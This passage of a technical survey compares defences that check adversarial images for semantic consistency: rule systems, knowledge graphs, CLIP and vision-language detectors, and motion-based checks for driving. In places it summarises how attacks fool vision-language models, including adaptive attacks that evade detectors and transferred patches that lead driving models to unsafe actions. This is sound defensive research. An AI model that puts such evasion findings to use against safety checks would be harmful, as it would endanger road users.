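KEMLP's formula would work for any subject, and the paper proves conditions under which auxiliary models improve accuracy. But Gürel and colleagues write that experts would have to design new rules for each application and that there is probably no universal way to design them. Road signs are also an unusually easy subject because designers gave them distinctive shapes and colours to help drivers tell them apart, while no single border shape identifies a cat or a chair.

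### LOGICDEF: rules about parts and places

Most objects do have typical parts and typical places, and a scene graph records both. Yang, Kerce and Fekri (2022), in *LOGICDEF*, give the example of a train that an adversarial patch has turned into a "cat". The object in question has doors and windows and stands on tracks, and it has no paws. LOGICDEF would use a rule such as

$$\mathrm{Train}(X)\leftarrow \mathrm{Has}(X,Y)\wedge \mathrm{Door}(Y)\wedge \mathrm{On}(X,Z)\wedge \mathrm{Tracks}(Z)$$

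which means that $X$ is a train if it has a door and is on tracks.

LOGICDEF finds most of its rules by itself, by searching the scene graphs of training images for chains of relations that lead from one object to another. It stores each relation as a matrix $M$ with a 1 wherever the relation connects two objects. If the vectors $x$ and $z$ each pick out one object, the product

$$x^{\top}M_1M_2\cdots M_{n-1}\,z$$

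counts the paths from $x$ to $z$ along that sequence of relations. A neural network learns which sequences are good evidence for which class. Each resulting rule has a confidence $\lambda$, the share of its predictions that are correct. The rule "an object that has an engine is an airplane" has a confidence of 0.94, and "an object that has a wing is an airplane" has 0.90.

Another 297 rules come from ConceptNet. Yang and colleagues collected its "has a" edges for the classes in their dataset and turned each edge into two rules. For example, "cat has tail" became "an object that has a tail is a cat" and "a part of a cat is a tail".

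Neither rule follows from the original fact that cats have tails. That fact makes a tail necessary for a cat, which would be a preventive rule in KEMLP, but LOGICDEF uses a tail as sufficient evidence for a cat. Taken literally, LOGICDEF's rule would classify every dog, horse and airplane as a cat. LOGICDEF therefore has to treat its rules as votes and limit the classes those votes can go to.

If $f(c)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$, the defended probability is

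$$P(c)\ \propto\ f(c)\,\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{j}\lambda_j R_j(x)\Big)$$

The sum covers the rules for class $c$, and $R_j(x)$ is 1 if rule $j$ applies to the object. The formula solves an optimisation problem that keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones while penalising broken rules. It improved accuracy by 30% over simply adding the votes.

The rules can move the new probabilities far from the old ones. Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 20, so a single rule with a confidence of 0.94 multiplies the probability of its class by $e^{18.8}$, or about 146 million. If the patched classifier gave "airplane" a probability of one in a million, detecting one engine would be enough to restore the label, provided that no rule supported another class.

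This strength makes it important which classes can receive votes. Birds and airplanes both have wings and tails, and a scene graph often lacks the detail that would distinguish them. LOGICDEF therefore considers only the 15 classes whose typical features are closest to those of the object, where the features come from the last convolutional layer of the attacked classifier. With $h$ for the object's features, and $u_C$ and $S_C$ for the mean and covariance of class $C$ in training, the distance is

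$$d_C=\sqrt{(h-u_C)^{\top}S_C^{-1}(h-u_C)}$$

The method works only if the patch changes the label without moving the object far from its true class in this feature space. If the true class is not among the nearest 15, no rule can recover it.

### What LOGICDEF's 97% and 86% measure

Yang and colleagues tested LOGICDEF on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects and their relations. They used 56,000 images for training and 26,000 for testing, with 150 object classes and 50 relation types. The attack placed a patch on an object, covering up to a fifth of its bounding box. The relations came either from the human annotations or from a program that generates scene graphs from images. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

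| Source of the relations | ConceptNet rules only | Mined rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a program | 29.5 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| Annotated by people | 31.3 | 33.6 | 34.9 |

Without a defence and without an attack, the classifier's accuracy was 36.1%. Adversarial training reached 15.2% under attack.

The paper's introduction says that the defended model achieves 97% of the accuracy obtainable without an attack, and 86% with rules from ConceptNet alone. These figures are ratios: 34.9 divided by 36.1 is about 97%, and 31.3 divided by 36.1 is about 86%. The defended classifier labels roughly one object in three correctly. (The paper's conclusion gives 94% instead of 97%, which does not match its own results.)

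Both ratios also rely on relations from human annotators, which a deployed camera would not have. With generated relations, they fall to 88% and 82%. These are still good results, since a generator makes many errors, and they are about twice the accuracy of adversarial training.

A ratio close to 100% also doesn't establish that LOGICDEF undoes nearly all the damage from the patch. With both sets of rules and human relations, accuracy on attacked buildings was 80.4%, compared with 63.9% for the undefended classifier on clean ones. For cats it was 59.3%, compared with 77.2%. The rules evidently supply information about buildings that the classifier lacked, and the gain there offsets incomplete repair in other classes. The paper's main results omit the defended classifier's accuracy on clean images, which is needed to measure the repair alone, and the undefended classifier's accuracy under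 attack.

The experiment gave LOGICDEF the correct boxes for all objects, and the patch did not target the scene graph. But the labels of neighbouring objects, such as "door" and "tracks", came from the same weak classifier. The rules worked to some extent even with these labels, which suggests that a better classifier would make them more useful, though they would then have less room to improve results on clean images.

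ConceptNet helped in another way when training examples were scarce. Its "is a" edges group classes into a tree, with cats under animals. Yang and colleagues first mined rules for animals in general and then refined them for cats. With 50 examples per class and generated relations, this raised accuracy from 19.5% to 23.1%. With 500 examples, the gain was only 0.6 points.

### Rules in training and in rejection

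KEMLP and LOGICDEF both apply their rules after the main classifier gives its answer. In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) also used rules to train the classifier. A multi-label classifier can assign one image several labels, such as "zebra", "ungulate" and "black stripes", and gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The rules state which combinations of labels make sense.

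To use a logical rule in training, the method turns it into a number that measures how badly the scores break it. For the rule "if $A$ and $B$, then $C$", with scores $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_C$, the penalty is

$$f_A\,f_B\,(1-f_C)$$

For the simpler rule "if it has hair, it is a mammal", scores of 0.9 for hair and 0.2 for mammal give a penalty of $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. If the mammal score were 0.95, the penalty would be 0.045.

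During training, the network minimises its usual error on labelled images plus a weighted sum of these penalties on all images. The penalties need no labels, which is useful because Melacci and colleagues kept the labels of only 30% of the training images. The network learns to give consistent answers on ordinary images, but nothing forces it to do so on images unlike those in training. To detect such images, the system rejects any new image whose total penalty exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to reject about 10% of clean validation images.

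The tests covered three datasets with different kinds of rule:

- ANIMALS has seven animals and a range of properties, with 16 if-then rules such as "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird". Another rule says that each image shows exactly one of the seven animals.
- CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 larger groups. Apart from a rule that only one class can apply, its rules only connect classes with groups, such as "an orchid is a flower".
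- PASCAL-Part has 20 objects and 44 parts. Its rules list the possible parts of each object and the possible owners of each part.

In ANIMALS, an ungulate that is white and has black stripes must be a zebra. If an attack changes "zebra" to "giraffe" but leaves the scores for the three properties high, the penalty is high whatever the zebra score, because a low score breaks this rule and a high score breaks the rule that allows only one animal.

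The table gives results, as percentages, for a network with a fine-tuned final convolutional layer. The attacker built each attack on a substitute model and did not know the rules. Neural Rejection, a defence that uses no rules, rejects images whose internal features are far from those of the training images.

| Defence | ANIMALS, clean | ANIMALS, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
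|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 51.2 | 59.4 | 48.4 |
| Rules in training | 99.1 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 51.6 |
| Rules for rejection | 92.7 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 55.1 |
| Rules for both | 93.2 | 98.3 | 56.7 | 60.2 |
| Neural Rejection | 98.6 | 91.0 | 59.7 | 58.0 |

The clearest benefit, in the second row, is on attacked ANIMALS images, where training with rules raised accuracy by 25.5 points even though the network had seen no attacks in training. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly.

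The rows with rejection need more caution because Melacci and colleagues counted every rejected attack as a correct answer and every rejected clean image as an error, which is why the combined defence scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones. A system that rejected everything would score 100% under attack and 0% on clean images. The 98.3% measures how often the system either labels an attacked image correctly or rejects it, so it is not comparable with KEMLP's robust accuracy, which counts only correct labels. Rejection lowers clean accuracy on ANIMALS by about six points.

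Neural Rejection did nearly as well, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On ANIMALS, when the researchers retrained only the last layer of the network, it scored 98.0% under the same attack, compared with 93.4% for the best version with rules. So some of what the rules detect is that an attacked image is unusual for the network, which a check without domain knowledge can also detect.

The rules were much less useful on CIFAR-100. If an attack changes the class from "orchid" to "shark" and the group from "flowers" to "fish", the answer is wrong but breaks no rule. Melacci and colleagues found that attacked images often received a wrong class together with its matching group, and they describe such outputs as strongly paired. All scores in their classifier depend on the same internal features of one network, so one change to the image can move several scores together. KEMLP's octagon detector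 is a separate network with a different input, which makes such a joint change less likely.

On PASCAL-Part, training with rules raised the main score on clean images from 70.4 to 75.0, but rejection worked better for networks trained without rules. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts, which leads to false detections during training. The form of the rules may also limit which attacks they can detect. For example, a motorbike must have at least one of a wheel, a headlight, a handlebar or a saddle, so an attack that makes the network label a bicycle as a motorbike does not break this rule as long as the network detects a wheel.

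### Random walks over ConceptNet

With written rules, someone must decide which facts matter. Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Object Detection Meets Knowledge Graphs*, instead used the structure of a knowledge graph to calculate a number for every pair of classes. They wanted to make object detectors more accurate, not more secure, but their method is a semantic-consistency check that corrects labels. Nies (2023), in *Semantic Information for Object Detection*, tested the method on street scenes and explained its steps.

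The calculation begins at one class in ConceptNet, such as "car", and follows edges at random from concept to concept. At each step there is a small chance of returning to "car", which prevents the walk from getting stuck far away. After many steps, the share of time that the walk spends at each concept settles down. The share for "bus" becomes the consistency value of the pair:

$$S_{\text{car},\text{bus}}=\lim_{t\to\infty}P(v_t=\text{bus}\mid v_0=\text{car})$$

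Suppose the graph contained only "car", "vehicle" and "bus", connected in a row, and the chance of returning was 20%. The walk would spend 38% of its time at "car", 44% at "vehicle" and 18% at "bus", so $S$ would be 0.18. A concept with no path to "car" would get 0. Repeating this for each class the detector can recognise gives a complete matrix. Before the walks, Nies removed edges that express opposites or contradictions, since they would connect concepts that do not belong together.

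The second step adjusts the detector's scores. Let $P_{b,l}$ be the original score for label $l$ in box $b$, and $\hat P_{b,l}$ the adjusted one. With $B$ boxes, the method chooses the adjusted scores that minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{b}\sum_{b'\neq b}\sum_{l,l'}S_{l,l'}\big(\hat P_{b,l}-\hat P_{b',l'}\big)^2+\alpha\sum_{b,l}B\,S_{l,*}\big(\hat P_{b,l}-P_{b,l}\big)^2$$

where $S_{l,*}$ is the sum of row $l$ of the matrix. The first term pulls the scores of related labels in different boxes towards each other. The second keeps each score close to its original value, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

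Suppose one box scores 0.9 for "car" and another scores 0.4 for "bus". If the two labels have a consistency of 1 with each other and 0 with everything else, including themselves, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the lowest total comes from lowering "car" to 0.73 and raising "bus" to 0.57. The nearby car supports the doubtful bus, and it could also support a fake bus that an attacker had created on a street. A giraffe there would have few related labels to support it, so its score would tend to fall in the full matrix, where each class is also related to itself.

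Fang and colleagues reported that the method increased recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, by up to 6.3 points without reducing average precision. Nies found much smaller effects on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with eight classes of road user and vehicle. With Faster R-CNN, the ConceptNet matrix raised recall from 35.60% to 35.88% and lowered average precision from 25.35 to 25.22. With DETR, recall rose by 0.15 points and average precision fell by 0.03. According to Nies, an earlier replication on COCO had also found effects of no more than 1%.

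Nies compared the ConceptNet matrix with two others. One used counts of how often classes occur together in the training images:

$$S_{l,l'}=\max\Big(\log\frac{n(l,l')\,N}{n(l)\,n(l')},\ 0\Big)$$

Here $n(l)$ and $n(l')$ count each class, $n(l,l')$ counts the pair, and $N$ is the total number of objects. The cut-off at zero gives two classes that appear together less often than chance the same value as two unrelated ones, so the matrix cannot mark a pair as suspicious. The other was a hybrid that built a small graph from the counts and ran random walks on it. Nies expected the hybrid to suit street scenes better, since a general graph might give more space to trains than to pedestrians. But with Faster R-CNN, the counts had the highest precision, 25.40, and the hybrid had the lowest, 25.01. Recall was almost the same for all three.

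With DETR, the adjustment moved some individual scores by as much as 0.94 in either direction, but overall precision hardly changed. Nies also found that DETR's precision could rise slightly when $\alpha$ was above 1, which gives the consistency term a negative weight and pushes related scores apart. The best of these settings raised precision from 21.84 to 22.19 but slightly lowered recall. Nies warns against reading much into such small differences, but they suggest that general knowledge about related concepts added little to what the detectors had already learned from street images.

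Nies did not test any attacks, so these results do not show whether the matrix would help against them. A detector that works well on clean images makes few errors for a consistency check to correct, whereas an attack could produce labels that clash with the rest of the scene. The method would be easy to reuse because it treats the detector as a black box, and the ConceptNet version needs only the detector's output and a list of class names. That generality may also be its weakness, because a walk over ConceptNet measures how closely two concepts are related, which is much less specific than a fact such as stop signs having eight sides.

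*UniShield* (2026), a more recent defence, uses a knowledge graph of attacks instead of objects. It addresses attacks on face recognition, including printed photographs, replayed videos, face swaps and adversarial examples. The graph links each type of attack to visible cues, and the researchers use it to create questions and answers that train a model to explain its verdicts in words. Such a graph can describe an attack in more detail than a rule about faces could, but unlike the octagon rule, it needs extending whenever someone invents a new attack.

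## Laboratory tests that use a vision-language model as the source of knowledge

KEMLP needed 19 networks to apply 24 rules to 12 road signs. ConceptNet covers far more subjects, but its measure of relatedness was too vague to improve object detectors on street scenes. A vision-language model could avoid both problems because it covers a wide range of subjects and can recognise them in images.

CLIP, a widely used model of this kind and a component of many others, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector $z_I$, its embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector $z_T$ of the same length. Training on pairs of images and captions makes the vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions, so the match between any image and any text is

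$$\mathrm{sim}(z_I,z_T)=\frac{z_I\cdot z_T}{\lVert z_I\rVert\,\lVert z_T\rVert}$$

With a vision-language model, a designer could write the prompt "a sign with eight sides" and score an image against it instead of training an octagon detector. A factory could use the same model with other prompts. Researchers also use such models to build scene graphs for augmented reality and to write rules automatically, but the defences below query the model directly. However, the model is itself a neural network that attacks can fool, and it has to process an image that an attacker may have altered.

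### Seventy prompts linked in a graph

The response-profile method of Vashagh and Razavi-Far scores each image against 70 general prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The prompts are the same for every dataset. The method then tests whether the list of 70 scores, $s$, looks like one that a clean image would produce.

Part of the test uses a graph whose nodes are the prompts. Each prompt is linked to those with the most similar text embeddings, and the links never change. With $A_{ij}$ as the strength of the link between prompts $i$ and $j$, the irregularity of the scores is

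$$E=\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2$$

Suppose two prompts have a link of strength 1. If an image scores 0.30 on one and 0.28 on the other, the pair adds 0.0004 to the total. Scores of 0.30 and 0.18 would add 0.0144, 36 times as much. An image that matches one prompt well should also match closely related prompts, so a high total is suspicious.

The method then smooths the scores over the graph. At each step, every score moves 15% of the way towards the average of its neighbours:

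$$s^{(q+1)}=0.85\,s^{(q)}+0.15\,G^{-1}A\,s^{(q)}$$

Here $G$ holds the total link strength of each prompt. The more the smoothing changes the list, the less the original scores agreed with the graph. Like the random walks over ConceptNet, this graph records only how closely concepts are related.

Two other tests don't use the graph. One measures how far the scores in the two strongest groups are from their usual values on clean images. The other repeats the scoring on three copies of the image with a slight shift, blur or change of contrast, because the embedding of an attacked image tends to be less stable. All the tests, together with simple statistics for each group, produce 43 numbers, which go into a small neural network trained on both clean and attacked images, whereas SCEME needed only clean ones.

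Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three versions of CLIP on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which are collections of small images with one label each. They used five attacks:

- PGD changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error, and keeps the total change under a cap.
- MI-FGSM does the same with momentum, so that each step also continues the previous ones.
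- CW looks for a small change that makes a wrong label win by a set margin.
- AutoAttack runs a standard series of strong attacks, although the Tiny-ImageNet tests used a simpler substitute.
- Flow moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

The detector's ROC-AUC was between 0.91 and 0.9995 when it was trained and tested on the same attack, and between 0.90 and 0.998 when it was trained only on PGD and tested on the other four. MI-FGSM is closely related to PGD, so CW and Flow are better tests of how the detector handles new attacks. Its scores on those two were still high, from 0.90 to 0.99.

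The graph features improve detection, but the features that measure stability under small image changes improve it more. In a test with PGD on CIFAR-10, the group statistics alone caught 74% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding the graph features raised this to 84%, adding the stability features instead raised it to 88%, and the full method reached 93%. A much simpler detector that uses only CLIP's highest class probability beat the full method in 6 of the 15 Tiny-ImageNet settings, but it was far less reliable elsewhere, with scores as low as 0.58 on STL-10. The full method takes about 30 milliseconds per image and the simpler detector takes 6, mostly because the full method runs the image encoder four times.

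*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to protect a separate classifier. The method uses ten prompts that describe damage to the image, such as "An image with noise" and "An image that contains tampering", and 200 clean images to establish the normal scores. It needs no training on attacks. Average ROC-AUC over seven attacks was 0.85 to 0.93 for four classifiers, but only 0.63 to 0.86 for CW and DeepFool, whose changes follow the edges of objects and look less like noise.

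This defence detects noise and does not check whether the scene makes sense. Its performance doesn't depend in any obvious way on what the prompts mean. "An image with noise" separated clean from attacked images well, while "A noisy image" was almost useless. Krakover and colleagues had to choose the prompts by hand, based on how well they worked on validation data, so some of the effort saved on writing rules goes into choosing prompts.

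### VALD: comparing a model's answers

Larger vision-language models, such as LLaVA, answer questions about an image in sentences. An attack can make such a model describe a dog with a frisbee as a red fire hydrant. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) repairs such answers in stages, so that most clean images skip the stages that need the most computation.

The first stage makes ten altered copies of the image $x$ by cropping its edges, masking some pixels, blurring it or compressing it. These changes, $T_1$ to $T_{10}$, should not affect what the image shows. The model's own image encoder computes an embedding $z$ for each copy, and VALD accepts the image as clean if

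$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathrm{sim}\big(z(x),z(T_k(x))\big)\ \geq\ \tau$$

Kadvil and colleagues set $\tau$ so that about 95% of clean images pass.

If an image fails, the model writes a caption for the original and for each copy. VALD converts the captions to vectors and computes how similar each caption is to all the others. Dividing caption $i$'s similarities by their sum gives a distribution $Q_i$, and the difference between two captions is

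$$D_{ij}=\sum_k Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

If no pair differs by more than a threshold, VALD keeps the original caption. Otherwise, the language model Gemma-3-27B receives all the captions without the image and writes a new one, with instructions to keep what most captions agree on and drop what appears in only one or two. In one example, the caption of the attacked image described a coconut beauty product, while the captions of the copies described a wooden bench in a snowy park. The final caption kept the bench and the snow.

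The table shows how similar in meaning the model's captions for COCO photographs are to captions written by people. Even on clean images, the score is only about 0.7. MF-ii and MixAttack use the weights of the image encoder, and M-Attack is a black-box attack.

| Image | LLaVA | with VALD | MiniGPT | with VALD | Qwen3-VL | with VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.722 | 0.723 | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
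| MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.716 | 0.217 | 0.706 | 0.534 | 0.711 |
| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.701 | 0.305 | 0.709 | 0.565 | 0.704 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.673 | 0.261 | 0.655 | 0.484 | 0.689 |

VALD restores most of the lost quality without reducing quality on clean images. An adversarially trained version of LLaVA scored lower both on clean images (0.672) and under the MF-ii attack (0.570).

Captioning an image takes 1.8 seconds without a defence. With VALD, it takes 1.9 seconds if the image passes the first stage and 22.9 seconds if it goes through every stage. When 5% of images were attacked, VALD averaged 3.8 seconds per image. SmoothVLM, an earlier defence that captions several copies of every image, takes 52.7 seconds. VALD's comparison of captions saves little time, because it clears only about 1% of clean images and comes after the slowest step, writing eleven captions.

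VALD also tolerates false alarms unusually well. When 95% of the images were clean, only about 57% of its alarms were real, and that share would be far lower if attacks were as rare as they probably are on the road. But a false alarm takes about 21 seconds of computing and doesn't make the answer worse. Running every stage on every clean image even raised LLaVA's score slightly, to 0.733. The delay is acceptable for a service that captions photographs, but even the 1.8 seconds that the undefended model needs is too long for a car.

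VALD uses two large models but relies on very little knowledge about the world. It checks whether a model gives the same answer to slightly different versions of a question, much as the patch detector in *We Can Always Catch You* does with enlarged regions, so it misses errors that survive the changes. In one photograph of two motorcycles, the model reported three in most of the altered copies, and the final caption also had three. M-Attack exploits a similar weakness by allowing for cropping while it builds the attack. When VALD used only crops, LLaVA's score under M-Attack was 0.359, the same as with no defence. A mixture of four kinds of change raised it to 0.673.

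### SATED: finding patches by their meaning

The patch defence SATED queries a multimodal model directly about whether anything in the image does not belong. Jing, Wang and colleagues (*False Positives Matter*, 2026) designed it because earlier patch removers also blank out harmless areas such as faces and shop windows.

The prompt describes adversarial patches to the model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, as limited areas that are designed to mislead a vision system and differ in style and meaning from the rest of the scene. The model scans the image for such areas. It then checks how each suspicious area relates to its surroundings and, if it finds a connection, reassesses whether the area is a patch. For the areas that remain, it outputs boxes, a written explanation and a repair instruction. A segmentation model traces the exact outline of each patch, and an image generator paints over it. None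 of these models needs training on patches.

Jing and colleagues tested 11 patches on photographs of pedestrians. The patches cut the average precision of the object detector YOLOv8 from 96.4 to between 50.1 and 94.2, and the SATED defence raised it to between 90.6 and 96.7. For one patch, average precision was 70.7 with the best earlier defence and 90.6 with SATED. In photographs of printed patches, the share of successful attacks on Faster R-CNN fell from 7.97% to 2.25%.

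SATED's largest improvement was in false positives. For three patches examined in detail, it removed a noticeable harmless area in 1% to 5% of attacked images, compared with 88% to 93% for the earlier method PAD. SATED found between 65% and 85% of the patches. For clean images, however, the paper reports only average precision, which by its own argument can miss the removal of harmless areas.

It is less clear how much of this comes from checking the scene. When Jing and colleagues left out the step that relates each area to its surroundings, the share of images with noticeable false positives rose, but to no more than 5.2% for any of four patches, so most of the improvement over earlier methods remained without that step. However, the initial description also mentions differences in meaning, and no experiment removed that part. A patch that fits its surroundings, such as a poster in the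 advertising panel of a bus shelter, would be a harder test of the idea than a bright shape on a pedestrian's chest.

SATED needs only a short description of patches in general. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a vision-language model similar examples from a growing library of known attacks. This method, also without training, classified up to 95% of images correctly with an open model and 98% with Gemini 2.0. But someone has to keep the library up to date, as with UniShield's graph of attacks on face recognition.

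### Replacing the classifier in a car

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, used vision-language models for the driving tasks themselves. They fine-tuned six models to name traffic signs, choose a steering direction to stay in the lane, and detect vehicles. The signs came from the German dataset that KEMLP used, and the other images came from the driving simulator CARLA. The table gives the loss of accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

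| Task | Attack | Conventional networks | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Shadow cast on the sign | 39.1 and 73.1 | 8.6 to 15.8 |
| Lane centring | Patch that looks like dirt on the road | 40.4 | 0.3 to 14.3 |
| Vehicle detection | Camouflage pattern on the vehicle | 33 to 35 | 0.1 to 7.1 |

NVILA-8B has the lowest losses for both lanes and vehicles. The paper's text omits this model and gives ranges that start at 4.9 and 5.2 points. The text also reports an average loss below 8%, but the paper's detailed results, averaged over all models and tasks, show a loss of 8.7 points for models trained on one task each and 8.3 for models trained on all three.

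These losses are much smaller than those of the conventional networks, which shows that one kind of classifier withstood three attacks better than another. The experiment did not test a consistency check, since it did not compare the output with a second one or use any rule or context in the decision. MohajerAnsari and colleagues suggest running such a model alongside a car's existing vision system, where disagreement between the two could raise an alarm, but they measured only the accuracy of each model alone.

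The study also weakens the claim that general models need no domain knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the six models named between 1% and 31% of the traffic signs correctly and chose the right steering direction in 21% to 51% of images. Fine-tuning them to be useful took thousands of labelled driving images. This may be less work than designing rules, but it has to be repeated for a new subject. Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, while the newer NVILA took 80, just within the 100 milliseconds that driving systems typically allow.

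### Whether the source of knowledge is itself exposed

A check is most useful when an attack on the main model does not corrupt the information the check relies on. KEMLP's separate octagon detector had this advantage. The vision-language defences differ in how far they keep the check separate from the main model.

| Defence | Does the model that supplies the knowledge process the attacked image? | Did the researchers aim attacks at the defence? |
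|---|---|---|
| Response profile | Yes, and it is also the model under attack | Yes |
| CLIP with noise prompts | Yes, as a second model | No, only at the classifier |
| VALD | The captioning model does; the language model receives only captions | No, only at image encoders |
| SATED | Yes, as a second model | Yes, but the paper gives no figures |
| Fine-tuned driving models | Yes, and it is also the classifier | No, the attacks came from work on conventional networks |

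The response-profile method is the most exposed because it computes all 70 of its scores from the same image embedding. An attacker who could move the embedding of a dog photograph exactly onto that of a genuine truck photograph would produce the truck's complete list of scores. The prompt graph could not detect this attack, and only the altered copies could still reveal it. Replacing an octagon detector with a prompt has the same problem, since one change to the embedding can raise the scores for "speed limit sign" and "a sign with four sides" together.

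Real attacks don't achieve a perfect match, but they still weaken detection. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far included their detector in the attacker's objective, its average ROC-AUC fell to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10. *GeoDetect* (2026), which judges an image by where its embedding lies relative to those of clean images, shows a similar weakness. With one version of CLIP, the score of the variant that uses distances to the nearest clean images fell from above 0.999 to between 0.67 and 0.74 under attacks aimed at it. Another variant, which estimates the local dimension of the embedding space from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, still scored between 0.83 and 0.95.

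The SATED paper reports only that an adaptive attack had almost no effect. Its other patches were designed to fool object detectors and segmentation models, so they provide little evidence of how Qwen2.5-VL would respond to a patch designed for it. The driving study has the same gap, and later work from an overlapping team suggests that the gap is large. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) optimised patches against three vision-language driving models in simulation and placed them on bus shelters and billboards. The models recommended the unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The models and tasks differed from those in the 2025 study, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that vision-language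 models are not inherently robust.

Using a second vision-language model as the check helps only if the same attack does not fool both. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a universal vulnerability of CLIP that also affects larger models with CLIP encoders. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) found that patches designed for one driving model kept 73% to 91% of their success against another, and that attacks transferred better between models with CLIP-type image encoders. The transferred patches worked in 65% to 79% of frames. Because the patches pushed both models towards the same unsafe action, a check that compared the models' recommendations would often have found that they agreed.

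## Tests with physical objects and moving scenes

A patch that fools two vision-language models at once does not change the object it is attached to. A car with a patch on its tailgate still has wheels, is about four metres long and keeps pace with the traffic. A defence can use video to check such facts, because a sequence of frames shows an object's speed and path as well as its appearance. If an object labelled "person" stays just ahead of a car driving at 40 mph, the label is almost certainly wrong.

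Researchers have tested this idea with screens mounted on trucks, patterns projected onto cars, cameras in moving vehicles, and existing video.

### PercepGuard: a person should move like a person

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, turned the idea into an alarm called PercepGuard. An object detector draws boxes in each frame, and a tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object. The resulting track is a list of boxes $b_i=(x_i,y_i,h_i,w_i)$, each with the coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network processes the boxes in order and updates a summary $g$ of the track:

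$$g_i=R(b_i,\,g_{i-1})$$

A final layer uses the summary to predict the object's class. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's label. The network receives no pixels, so the check works the same way whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a projector.

The boxes only describe motion relative to the camera. A truck ahead of a moving car can stay in the middle of the image, and so can a pedestrian in front of a parked car. One version of PercepGuard therefore adds the speed of the camera's own car, which separates the two cases.

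Man and colleagues first pasted patches into BDD100K, a collection of real American driving videos, to make the vision system classify cars as people. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of these attacks when the attacker did not know about the defence, and raised false alarms on 5% of unattacked objects. It needed about five frames, which the paper equates with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames spanned 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 40 mph travels about 14 metres.

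Motion patterns did not transfer perfectly between datasets. When the researchers trained the network on simulated scenes from CARLA and tested it on BDD100K, detection of the smallest patches fell to 92% and the false-alarm rate rose to 17%. They also advise against training the network on American roads and then deploying it in Britain without further training.

In the physical test of PercepGuard, a car with a dashboard camera followed a pickup truck that displayed a pattern on a 40-inch screen mounted on its back. In other runs, a small projector in the car cast the pattern onto the truck. Some patterns were ordinary pictures of people or stop signs, and others were patches optimised to get the truck classified as a person. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses occurred at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian walking ahead of the car.

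With only 45 attacks, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 85% to 99%. The drives took place in a parking garage and on a campus street, the latter only at night because daylight overwhelmed the screen and the projector. People drove both vehicles, and the researchers ran PercepGuard on the recordings afterwards. They report no false-alarm rate for the drives.

PercepGuard cannot check an object that the detector has missed, because a missed object has no track. It also cannot catch the stickered stop sign attack, since stop signs and speed limit signs both stand still. Detecting that attack requires knowledge about shape, such as KEMLP's octagon rule.

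### PhySense: size, texture, behaviour and interactions

PercepGuard reduces an object to a moving rectangle. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, combined motion with other physical evidence, and their defence corrects labels as well as raising alarms. It begins with a model that estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from ordinary camera images. The centre of the box, $c$, gives the object's position, and changes in position give its speed and acceleration. With $f$ frames per second, the acceleration along one axis is

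$$a(t)=f^2\Big[c(t)-2c\big(t-\tfrac1f\big)+c\big(t-\tfrac2f\big)\Big]$$

PhySense uses four kinds of evidence about what an object is:

- **Size.** PhySense compares the length, width and height of the box with those of known objects. If most objects of a certain length in the training data are cars, that length is evidence for "car".
- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions of the surface and describes the pattern of light and dark around each pixel. A classifier then estimates whether the surface looks like, for example, metal or clothing.
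- **Behaviour.** A recurrent network recognises actions such as a vehicle turning left. The researchers trained it on 13,857 labelled examples, and simple physical rules remove impossible answers, such as a turn by an object whose direction of travel has not changed.
- **Interactions.** If two objects are on course to reach the same point at about the same time, or are very close together, PhySense treats them as interacting. Further rules distinguish 25 types of interaction, such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist.

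Interactions are useful for detecting attacks because other road users respond to the real object. If an attack makes the vision system classify a car as a pedestrian, the driver behind it still follows it as a car.

### How PhySense chooses a label

The reasoning module is a conditional random field, a model that chooses the labels of connected items together instead of one at a time. Each object is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two objects that interact. For a set of labels $y$, the total score is

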